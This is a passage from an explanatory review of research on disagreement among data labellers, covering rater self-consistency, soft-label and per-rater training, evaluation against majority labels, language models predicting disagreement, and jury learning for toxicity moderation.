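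They also found that whether raters withdrew a label depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the item. A rater one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the odds of withdrawing a label. A low number of admitted errors may therefore mean that a rater was accurate or that they were reluctant to admit mistakes.

The analysis is weakest on momentary noise. Measuring it requires the same person to label the same item more than once. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label in two ways, with and without considering its reason, and treated the two scores as repeated measurements.

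### Raters who disagree with themselves

Few studies have the same raters label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 publications that reported doing this among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. They then had 16 online raters label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later.

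| Task | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The inconsistency came from all the raters, not just a few careless ones. Even the most consistent rater matched their own earlier labels only 81.5% of the time, and the least consistent did so 67.5% of the time.

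Comparing the two columns gives a rough idea of how much disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Two raters gave different labels 33.3% of the time, and one rater labelling the same item twice gave different labels 25.8% of the time. So each rater's own inconsistency could account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between raters, or about two-thirds for natural language inference. These estimates assume that raters didn't remember their earlier answers. The shares may also be quite different for ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately picked items that raters disagreed on.

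These figures call for some caution about the opposite conclusion in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation*, that much of the variation lies between people and not in one person's uncertainty. The paper bases this on its raters choosing just one label in 83% of their responses, although they could choose several for a pair. But a rater can be sure of one label today and equally sure of another in two weeks.

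Keeping every rater's label as that person's perspective is riskier than it sounds, because raters might change a quarter of their labels on contested items within two weeks. But a changed label isn't always an error. A rater may picture Tommy hitting himself one day and hitting an intruder another day, and both readings are reasonable.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that having raters label the same items again would distinguish matters of opinion from ambiguous items. They expected raters to disagree with one another on both, but to change their own answers only on the ambiguous items. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The idea may still be sound, but confirming it would require a more reliable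 way to sort the items.

### Tired raters and badly designed tasks

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivists pay too little attention to how raters work. Labelling is often tedious, solitary and badly paid, and Valette compares it to a production line. Tired or hungry raters may answer differently, so "variation can indeed be an effect of arduous working conditions". A dataset that keeps every label may therefore include some that reflect exhaustion rather than a point of view. Valette also accuses perspectivists of confusing sincerity with truth, because a label can express exactly what a rater thinks and still be wrong about the text.

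Valette proposes fewer, broader judgments that take more thought and pay better, since finer distinctions bring more variation. The position paper has no data, but Xu and Jurgens cite studies that support parts of its argument. These studies found that detailed rating scales produce more variation than two-way choices, and that fatigue and item order change people's answers.

But poor conditions can't fully explain the disagreement. Weber-Genzel's raters had relevant training, received standard pay and spent about three minutes on each pair of sentences in the first round. They still upheld conflicting labels for at least a quarter of the pairs.

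Poor task design is harder to detect than tiredness. A tired rater will probably answer differently after a rest, so repeated labelling can expose the problem. But if the instructions don't say whether two sentences are about the same man, one rater may always assume they are and another that they aren't. Each will repeat their own labels two weeks later and stand by their reasons, so the disagreement will look like a lasting difference in perspective. A project can test for this by clarifying the instructions for some raters and checking whether the disagreement disappears. Most of it did when Röttger and colleagues gave raters detailed guidelines on hate speech.

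## Training experiments: single labels, soft labels and models of individual raters

A project with several labels for each item can train its model on the majority label, the soft label or each rater's labels separately.

The choice affects training through the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If $t_k$ is the share of the target that goes to answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer, then

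$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log q_k$$

Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic and two call it harmless, and let $q$ be the model's probability of "toxic". The majority label sets the target for "toxic" to 1, and the soft label sets it to 0.6:

$$L_{\text{majority}} = -\log q \qquad\qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

| Model's probability of "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
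|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the slope of the loss is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.6$. Any more confidence than that increases the loss.

A developer could also skip the counting and train on all five labels as separate examples. The total loss is then

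$$-3\log q - 2\log(1-q) = 5\,L_{\text{soft}}$$

which has the same minimum at 0.6. The only difference is that items with more labels count for more.

Single labels and soft labels don't record who disagreed. In one dataset, raters A and B might always be the two who say "harmless", while in another the two dissenters change from comment to comment. The soft labels could be identical in both datasets, but A's label for the next comment would be predictable only in the first.

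In practice, majority labels push a model towards certainty less than the table suggests, because the model has to give similar answers to comments it can't tell apart. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call each of these comments toxic, and three raters label each one. The majority label will then be "toxic" for about 64.8% of the comments, so a model trained on majority labels does best by predicting 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a model trained on soft labels. With so few raters per item, the two kinds of training should often lead to the same decisions.

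The best-known early test of soft labels for images used CIFAR-10H, a set of human soft labels for small photographs in ten categories. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) compared several ways of giving image classifiers further training. One used each photograph's own soft label, and another used one soft label for the whole category. Comparing the two tests whether it helps to know that a particular cat looks like a dog, beyond knowing that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs. A third method used single labels sampled from the human answers, which should have the same optimum as the soft label. The paper concluded that training on human uncertainty makes classifiers more robust.

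### One output per rater

A model can keep track of who disagreed by predicting each rater's labels separately. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Who Said What* for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Krause's specialists graded. Their training set had 126,522 photographs, each graded by a few doctors from a pool of 54. A shared part of their network processed each photograph and fed 31 separate outputs. Thirty predicted the grades of individual doctors who had each graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last covered the remaining doctors.

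| What the network learned | Errors on the five-grade scale |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades (the soft label) | 23.83% |
| Labels adjusted for each doctor's estimated accuracy | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, averaged | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, weighted | 20.58% |

Separate outputs probably helped because a photograph's soft label depends on which doctors happened to grade it. The network with 31 outputs can average the predicted opinions of all the doctors for every photograph, which removes much of this chance variation.

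Guan and colleagues set the weights by using the outputs for doctors who had not graded a photograph to predict the grades of those who had. A doctor's output gained weight if it helped predict other doctors' grades. Like Dawid and Skene's model, this method would give too little weight to a doctor who was right about something most others got wrong.

The researchers measured the errors in the table against grades that three retina specialists had agreed on through discussion, and they removed those specialists' own grades from the training data. The study therefore tests whether the network came closer to an answer agreed on by other experts, while most training experiments test only whether a model predicts the raters.

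Guan and colleagues also showed that a network can be far more accurate than the labels it is trained on. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and changed half of the labels to random wrong digits. Its error rate rose from 1.01% to 2.29%, and to 8.23% when 80% of the labels were wrong. Even at 80%, each image had a 20% chance of keeping its right label and only about a 9% chance of getting any particular wrong one, so the right label was still the most common among similar images.

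Training can therefore partly replace a vote, because it averages out random slips across many similar items. Like a vote, it can't correct shared errors. If most raters mistake the same kind of lesion for dust, the model will learn the same mistake.

For text, the standard version comes from Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A language model called BERT turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. Every rater then has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a predicted label. Since most raters see only some of the texts, each text trains only the outputs of those who labelled it. If $A_i$ is the set of raters who labelled text $x_i$, and $p_j$ is the output for rater $j$, the loss is

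$$L = -\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \log p_j(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

For the toxic comment above, the outputs might be near 1 for three raters and near 0 for the other two. Their average is still about 0.6, but the model also predicts which raters would dissent.

The researchers tested a model of individual raters on seven yes-or-no tasks: hate speech, with 18 raters, and six emotions, with 82. The model predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread between its outputs also matched human disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty. One reason may be that majority labels are inconsistent. If two similar posts go to different raters, one may be voted hateful and the other not, even though each rater was consistent.

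Separate outputs become unwieldy with thousands of raters. An embedding model instead stores a short list of numbers, $e_j$, for each rater. A single shared function $\phi$ combines it with the text's numbers, $h_i$:

$$p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big)$$

Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Xu and Jurgens point out that this approach works with thousands of raters who each labelled only a few items. Raters who label alike can end up with similar numbers, so what the model learns from one helps it predict the other. Jury learning builds on such embeddings.

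### Grouping raters who agree

A third option is to model groups of raters. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting: Agreement-Based Clustering*, calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters on the items they both labelled. They use one minus kappa as the distance between the two raters, then sort the raters into clusters, usually three, with a standard algorithm. The raters in each cluster vote on a label for each item, and the model has one output per cluster.

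Their Nigerian Pidgin data shows why clustering raters might help. Eleven raters took part, but one labelled 46% of the texts and another less than 4%, which gives a model of the second rater little to learn from. Clustering pools the labels of several people, which gives a model more data.

The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clustering made a difference in only 15 of the datasets. In the other 25, the same few raters labelled everything, and the method treats each rater as a cluster. The scores below are averages over those 15 datasets for models with a shared encoder. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label.

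| What the model learned | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 52.7 |
| One output per rater | 57.2 |
| One output per cluster | 64.1 |

Clusters beat the majority label in all 15 datasets and individual raters in 11. But in three of the 15, the majority-label model scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving every text the same label. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, 66% of the texts are neutral, and the model scored 26.5, the same as answering "neutral" every time. Training presumably failed in these cases. Without those three datasets, the advantage of clusters over the majority label shrinks from 11.4 points to 5.8, which is still a useful gain.

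Belay and colleagues then combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the majority label. Their results therefore suggest that learning from groups of raters helps a model predict the majority label, but don't show that the model represents minorities any better.

### The problem with scoring against the majority

Many training experiments score models by their accuracy against the majority label, which hides the benefit of modeling disagreement. Suppose raters A and B call a comment toxic and C calls it harmless. One model predicts all three answers correctly, and another predicts "toxic" for everyone. Both get full credit, because most of each model's predictions are "toxic". If the first model reported C's answer instead, it would be marked wrong. Accuracy also treats a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 60% the same as one that gives it 99%.

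One alternative is to compare distributions. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share for each answer. If the raters split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 100 to 0, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the maximum is 2. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the answers are. If everyone rates a remark 1 for sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of 2 and 5 for a prediction of 6, while the Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

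These distances are calculated as if the observed shares were exact, but three raters give only a rough idea of what people in general think. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a model that predicted exactly 60% would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.46 from the labels of three randomly chosen raters. A distance above zero may therefore come from the small sample rather than a fault in the model.

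The other option is to check each prediction against the label of the rater it was meant for. The evaluation framework PersEval does this, as does the LeWiDi competition discussed below. This method rewards a model for predicting C's label correctly, but only slightly. If a third of the items split two to one and the rest were unanimous, a model that always predicted the majority label would be wrong about only 11% of the individual labels. If minorities matter to a project, it should therefore report the score on dissenting labels separately.

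All of these measures show how well a model predicts raters' answers, not which rater was right. A model that reproduced all of a careless rater's answers, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score for that rater.

### Why scores drop on disputed items

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three kinds of training on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers scored every model against the majority label. The last column gives the models' average confidence in their wrong answers on posts that split the raters between "hateful" and "offensive".

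| What the model learned | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One output per rater, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Training on soft labels barely changed accuracy, and separate outputs lowered accuracy on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training can recover the information lost in the majority vote, and that projects need to change how they collect labels.

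The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion, because much of it comes from the scoring. Suppose there are only two possible labels, 60% of all possible raters would call a post toxic, and three raters label it. The majority label would be "toxic" 77% of the time when the three agree and 60% of the time when they split. A model that predicted the 60% exactly and always answered "toxic" would therefore be 77% accurate on agreed posts and 60% accurate on disputed ones. If 80% of raters would call the post toxic, the figures are 98.5% and 80%. HateXplain has three labels, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of 17 or 18 points could appear without any fault in the training.

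The third model was also at a disadvantage because it estimated how the whole pool of raters would label a post, but the researchers scored it against a vote of three. It made this estimate by averaging its outputs for 106 raters, only a few of whom had labelled any given post. Averaging also evens out the probabilities, which helps explain the lower confidence. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide minority predictions that the model had learned for individual raters.

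The study is more persuasive about the source of the disagreement. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted mostly the same words, so careless reading is unlikely to explain most of these splits. The researchers recommend replacing the two labels with a scale of harm from 1 to 5 and predict that raters would then disagree less. However, the research that Xu and Jurgens cite on detailed rating scales suggests that raters would disagree more.

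Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, ran a fairer test of separate outputs. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all of its comments as sexist or not, so the model could predict the same three people who had labelled the comment. These are the averages for two Arabic language models on comments from all three dialects:

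| What the model learned | Macro-F1 against the majority | Manhattan distance from the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft label | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| One output per rater | 0.774 | 0.447 |

The differences in F1 could easily be due to chance. The distances fell, but Bazaid and Zubiaga found a clear change in only five of their 16 comparisons with majority-label training.

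Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the raters' labels on disputed comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. This would happen if the model became less sure about everything. Lowering a prediction from 95% to 80% improves it for a comment that two of three raters called sexist, but worsens it for a comment that all three called sexist.

### Predicting which items raters will dispute

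To send disputed comments to a human moderator, a project needs a model that is less sure about those comments than about the others. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that the model is less sure about a randomly chosen disputed comment than about a randomly chosen unanimous one. On the combined test set, soft-label training scored about 0.64 and majority-label training about 0.61. A program that only weighted the words in each comment scored 0.60.

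Most of the disagreement seems to have come from stable differences between raters, which the models could barely predict from the text. When raters unknowingly labelled one of 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time. Any two raters gave different labels to about 23% of comments, so each rater's own inconsistency could explain less than a third of the disagreement.

The study also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI. When asked how many of the three raters would call a comment sexist, it matched both the majority (0.809) and the raters' shares (0.398) more closely than the trained Arabic models did. But it was no better than the simple program at ranking disputed comments, with an AUC of 0.60.

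The model mostly erred by calling too many comments sexist. When asked for a plain yes or no, it flagged more than half of the comments that only one rater had called sexist. Among the Moroccan raters, it agreed 83–85% of the time with the two who called over half the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the third, who called 35% sexist. A model can therefore score well against the majority label while agreeing much more with some raters than with others.

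More reasoning doesn't obviously help models predict how raters will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. Each model estimated what share of raters would choose a given answer when judging hate speech, emotion or which of two chatbot replies was better. On items that strongly divided the raters, the reasoning models came closer to the actual share in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, while making the reasoning models think longer rarely made a significant difference.

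However, these divided items are a poor test. The researchers chose items on which a third to a half of the raters were in the minority, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models were off by 19 to 29 points on average. A small model trained on human labels was off by only 9 points on the chatbot replies, but on a random sample of replies, its predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the actual disagreement (0.003). It presumably did well on the divided items by giving middling answers to everything.

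On random samples, the reasoning and chat models identified disputed items about equally well. For hate speech, the average correlation was 0.37 for the reasoning models and 0.36 for the chat models. The clearest fault of the reasoning models is therefore their overly extreme estimates for disputed items.

Ni and colleagues add that well-calibrated confidence cannot replace predictions of rater disagreement. A model can be fully confident in an answer that 60% of raters chose and count as perfectly calibrated, because the answer matches the majority label. Its confidence would not show that the other 40% disagreed.

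### Predicting the dissenters

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements competition (LeWiDi). Models had to predict the soft labels in one task and each rater's own labels in the other. There were four datasets, one of which consisted of the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel's four raters had labelled. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, but only six attempted both tasks on every dataset.

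On that dataset, the best team had an error rate of 12.4% for individual labels, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common answer. The irony task was much harder because it had 506 raters and nine languages. The best team's error rate there was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

Besides the difference in the number of raters, Weber-Genzel's raters had written a reason for every label, and the three best systems for that dataset used those reasons. A reason such as "the premise gives no highest price" nearly reveals the label, so these results may overstate how well a model could predict a rater's labels from the sentences alone.

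The three best systems overall predicted each rater's label first and then calculated the soft label from those predictions. This is good evidence that recording which rater gave which label helps even when a project needs only the share of raters who chose each label. In the winning system, examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Another team did get better results by including nationality and ethnicity. But every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether the systems could predict a new rater's labels.

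Average scores like these can also hide poor predictions for the people who disagree most. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured the error for each rater. The more often a rater disagreed with others, the worse the predictions were. Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25.

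Raters who had provided fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict. This is surprising because Belay and colleagues attribute the weak results of individual models partly to raters with too few labels. Neither study tested this directly by removing some of a rater's labels to see whether the predictions got worse.

Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret their main result as a bias towards people with popular opinions. That may be right, but a rater who clicks at random would also disagree with everyone and be impossible to predict. Their measure of disagreement can't distinguish a random rater from someone with an unusual but consistent view, or from an expert who sees what the others miss. Having the raters label some items again, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, would help identify those who click at random. If a rater gives the same unusual answers again, the model is at fault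 for predicting them poorly.

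## Jury learning: choosing whose judgments decide

Suppose 40% of raters found a comment toxic. A moderator might act differently if that 40% included almost every rater from the group the comment insults. Once a model predicts each rater's label separately, a developer can choose which raters' predictions decide the outcome. Jury learning, developed in work led by Mitchell Gordon, is a method for making that choice openly.

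### How often people disagree with the majority label

Jigsaw, a Google unit, published a large set of online comments labeled for toxicity. The best published model for it had an ROC AUC of 0.95 against the raters' combined labels, which made the problem look nearly solved. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model could match individual raters' views.

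They first removed some of the noise, since a rater's label may be a slip. Some raters had labelled the same comment twice. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, their two labels will differ with probability

$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

On comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.18. Suppose that six of ten raters call such a comment toxic. If $s$ is the share whose usual answer is "toxic", then

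$$0.6 = s(1-p) + (1-s)p$$

This gives an $s$ of about 0.65, so removing the noise turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer. It would be perfect against majority labels, but its AUC against the raters' usual answers was 0.73. A real model's AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against the raters' usual answers. The imaginary model also matched only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgments, so about half of those judgments were on comments that most raters considered harmless.

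The figure of 0.73 depends on how noise is estimated. It would be 0.70 with no correction and 0.81 with another estimate, which Gordon and colleagues designed for datasets without repeated labels. A model could also exceed the AUC of 0.73, which they treat as a ceiling, by ranking comments by the share of people who find them toxic. A model that always gives the majority's answer treats a comment that 5% of people find toxic the same as one that 45% do. But no model that gives one verdict per comment can agree with more raters than the majority label does.

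### How a jury reaches its verdict

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used another set of 107,620 comments. Five people had rated each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), out of a pool of about 17,000 raters who also gave details such as their race, gender, age and politics. The method works as follows:

1. The model has an embedding (a list of numbers) for the comment and for each rater, and adds one for each group that raters belong to.
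2. A network combines the three to predict the score that a particular rater would give, much as a film service predicts whether a customer will like a film.
3. The operator, for example a platform's moderator, allots the seats on a jury, usually 12. A seat can go to a group, to a combination such as Black women, or to a named rater.
4. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries.
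5. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. An average of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

Poor predictions for a few jurors may distort one jury's average but will seldom change the median across all 100 juries, though errors that affect most jurors will change it. The software also reports how many juries reached the opposite verdict. The operator can change the jury's composition to suit the subject, for example by adding six women when a post mentions #MeToo.

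### Two juries, two verdicts

Suppose a comment mocks people who pray. The model predicts an average score of 1.5 from raters who consider religion important and 0.7 from the others.

| Seats for religious raters | Seats for others | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.90 | Harmless |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | Harmless |
| 5 | 7 | 1.03 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.10 | Toxic |

A jury with three religious members keeps the comment, and a jury with six removes it. The predictions for each kind of rater are the same in both cases, so the operator's choice of jury makeup determines the outcome.

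A counterfactual jury is the smallest change of composition that would reverse a verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ has now and $p_k^*$ the number after the change, the software minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while keeping the total at 12 and requiring the opposite verdict. Starting from three religious jurors, the answer is five, because moving one seat is not enough. Somebody whose post was removed could use this to see how much the decision depended on the jury. If every group's average were above 1, no allocation of seats would save the post.

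After choosing the jury, one must still choose how to combine its members' ratings. If each member of the jury of five religious and seven other jurors gave their group's average score, seven of the 12 would rate the comment below the threshold of 1, so a majority vote would keep it. Averaging the scores would remove it, because the religious jurors' scores are further above the threshold than the others' are below it.

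Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, found a similar effect when applying juries to chatbot answers. Each juror was a small reward model, which learns to score AI answers from a person's preferences. The people were simulated, with moral values typical of the 16th, 20th or 21st century. Single-century juries chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed-century juries did so in only one of three. On gender equality, the mixed juries usually chose the 16th-century jurors' favourite answer under two of the rules and the 20th-century jurors' favourite under the other two. Freedman set the values by hand, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people, but the voting rule probably matters most for the diverse juries that the method is meant to allow.

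### How well the model predicts its jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on comments it had not seen and measured the average gap between predicted and actual scores on the scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model used | All raters | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (standard classifier) | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Text and groups | 0.81 | – | – |
| Text, groups and individual raters | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

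The standard classifier was noticeably worse at predicting Black raters' judgments, and jury learning removed most of that difference. Most of the overall improvement came from information about individual raters rather than about their groups.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same design on five datasets, with less favourable results. The design was often second best, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used to develop it. One likely reason is that only 40% of raters overlapped between the training and test data in that dataset, compared with at least 85% in the others, so the model had no earlier ratings from many of the people it had to predict. This matters less for a real jury, whose members all come from the training data. Jurors with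 unusual opinions are a bigger worry, because models of individual raters predict them less well.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, each to fill a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform, to see what juries people would want. They analysed 16 of the juries. The dataset's raters were 74% White, so 12 of them would typically include about three non-White people. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many, or about nine.

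The average prediction error for the jurors the moderators had chosen was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. The juries' verdicts differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two raters disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The lower error is good evidence that the new verdicts better reflected the chosen jurors' opinions. It doesn't show that the verdicts were more accurate. It doesn't even show that a community would prefer them, because the platform was imaginary and had no members to ask.

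It is also unclear how many verdicts changed because of the moderators' choices, since the comparison replaced both the standard classifier with a different model and the original raters with a different jury. Two models will differ on some borderline comments even if they represent the same people, and borderline comments tend to be divisive. Giving the jury model a jury that matched the original raters would have separated the two effects.

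### Asking the people whom a comment targets

An operator may not recognise whom a comment insults, or may pick jurors who share the operator's own view. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore automated the choice. One part of their system identifies the groups a comment targets, and another predicts how raters from those groups would score it. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of these groups are the most affected and usually know the most about the harm.

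On the same toxicity dataset, the system reduced the error in predicting the targeted raters' average score from 0.76 to 0.59. For individual targeted raters, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

Finding the right group was harder. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the system identified exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of the right ones for 81. If it misses the targeted group, the comment gets the wrong jury, which nobody chose. The rule is also unclear when a comment accuses one group of harming another.

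Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the system more cautiously, by sending a comment to human moderators when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. A wrong prediction then takes up a few minutes of a moderator's time. This seems better than letting the system decide, at least until it identifies targets more reliably.

### Who should choose the jury?

Jury learning gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. Their main reply is that standard classifiers also have a jury, made up of whoever signed up to label the data, and that hardly anyone examines it. They want platforms to publish the composition of their juries and let people affected by the decisions challenge it.

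Publishing the jury's composition would help, but it wouldn't stop operators from choosing jurors for the verdicts they expect. Three of the moderators said they based their choices partly on whether a group was likely to find the same things toxic as other groups do. An operator could also use the search for counterfactual juries to find an innocent-looking composition that gives the desired result.

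In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper on training chatbots with human feedback, Coyne (2026) distinguishes two reasons for following raters' judgments. The judgments may be evidence, because the raters are likely to be right, or they may carry authority, because the raters have a right to decide even if no answer is correct. Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but argues that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer consents to their having it. A jury that an operator picks by hand, and can replace after an unwelcome verdict, would have trouble meeting either condition.

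Seven moderators cited a group's relevant experience or knowledge as a reason, and six cited past harm or marginalisation. Giving experts extra seats makes sense when a question has a right answer, but experts can make the same mistake, as the doctors did when they marked medical relations that the sentences didn't express. If the dispute is about values, giving one group extra seats needs a political justification, which better predictions can't provide. Xu and Jurgens find the same gap in this research generally, because its fairness tests describe how models treat different groups but mostly don't address how models should treat them.

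Coyne also warns that a company could keep control of its decisions while presenting them as the raters', and calls this "responsibility laundering". Gordon and colleagues raise a similar risk and conclude that platforms remain responsible for what their classifiers do.

### Do demographic seats represent a group?

Reserving a jury seat for "a woman" or "a conservative" assumes that the trait is related to how the person judges. Jury learning avoids the crudest stereotyping because it predicts each juror's judgment individually and shows where that juror falls within their group's range. But even if the model predicts six women's judgments accurately, those women represent women's views on a comment only if six others would usually give a similar result.

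Demographic traits are fairly weak predictors of how a person will rate a comment. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, the model's error in predicting individual ratings was 0.88 with the text alone, and adding the rater's race didn't change it. Adding race, the rater's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, and the social media they used reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding a full set of demographic details. A platform could therefore allot some jury seats by experience or attitude and ask its raters fewer intrusive questions.

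In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained a language model on five sets of ratings. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding an identification number improved them much more. Demographic details barely improved predictions for raters outside the training data. For raters in the training data, they helped mainly when a rater's combination of traits was unique and so worked like an identification number.

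The same thing may have happened in the toxicity data. Fleisig and colleagues report that fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles, which combined demographics and survey answers, belonged to more than one rater. Their best model used these full profiles, so it may have learned about individuals as well as groups. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon's team never tested a model that used rater identification numbers without group information, so it is unclear how much group information adds once a model has the rater's identification number.

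*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of socio-demographic traits substantially help explain raters' differences over toxic content, even though single traits had not helped in earlier work on the same data. But the more traits a profile includes, the fewer people share it, so such evidence is most convincing when it holds for new raters.

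Narrow groups also cause a practical problem because the jury software does not allot seats to a group with too few raters. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats moderators requested for this reason. The people who lose these seats belong to rare combinations of groups, and a majority vote is also most likely to override their views.

### Language models as jurors

Asking a language model to answer as a Black woman or a retired man would be much cheaper than collecting ratings from thousands of people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this approach with 23 openly available models. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite texts were, first without a profile and then with one or two demographic traits. The paper compared their ratings with the spread of ratings from real people with those traits.

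Without an identity profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved them towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Profiles with two traits made this worse. A simulated jury could therefore have the right number of minority seats and still represent minorities less well than a model given no profile.

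One comment in the study expressed hope that male politicians would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive rating. When prompted to answer as a woman, one of the larger models gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and the most offensive rating almost none, so it predicted a single opinion where the women had disagreed.

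The study had about six ratings per text, so it often had only a handful of people from each group to compare with. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses data that would allow a firmer test, because at least 50 members of the targeted group rated each of its 120 comments. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may behave differently. Until somebody shows that they do, predictions trained on real people's ratings are a safer basis for a jury.

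### Jurors who never talk

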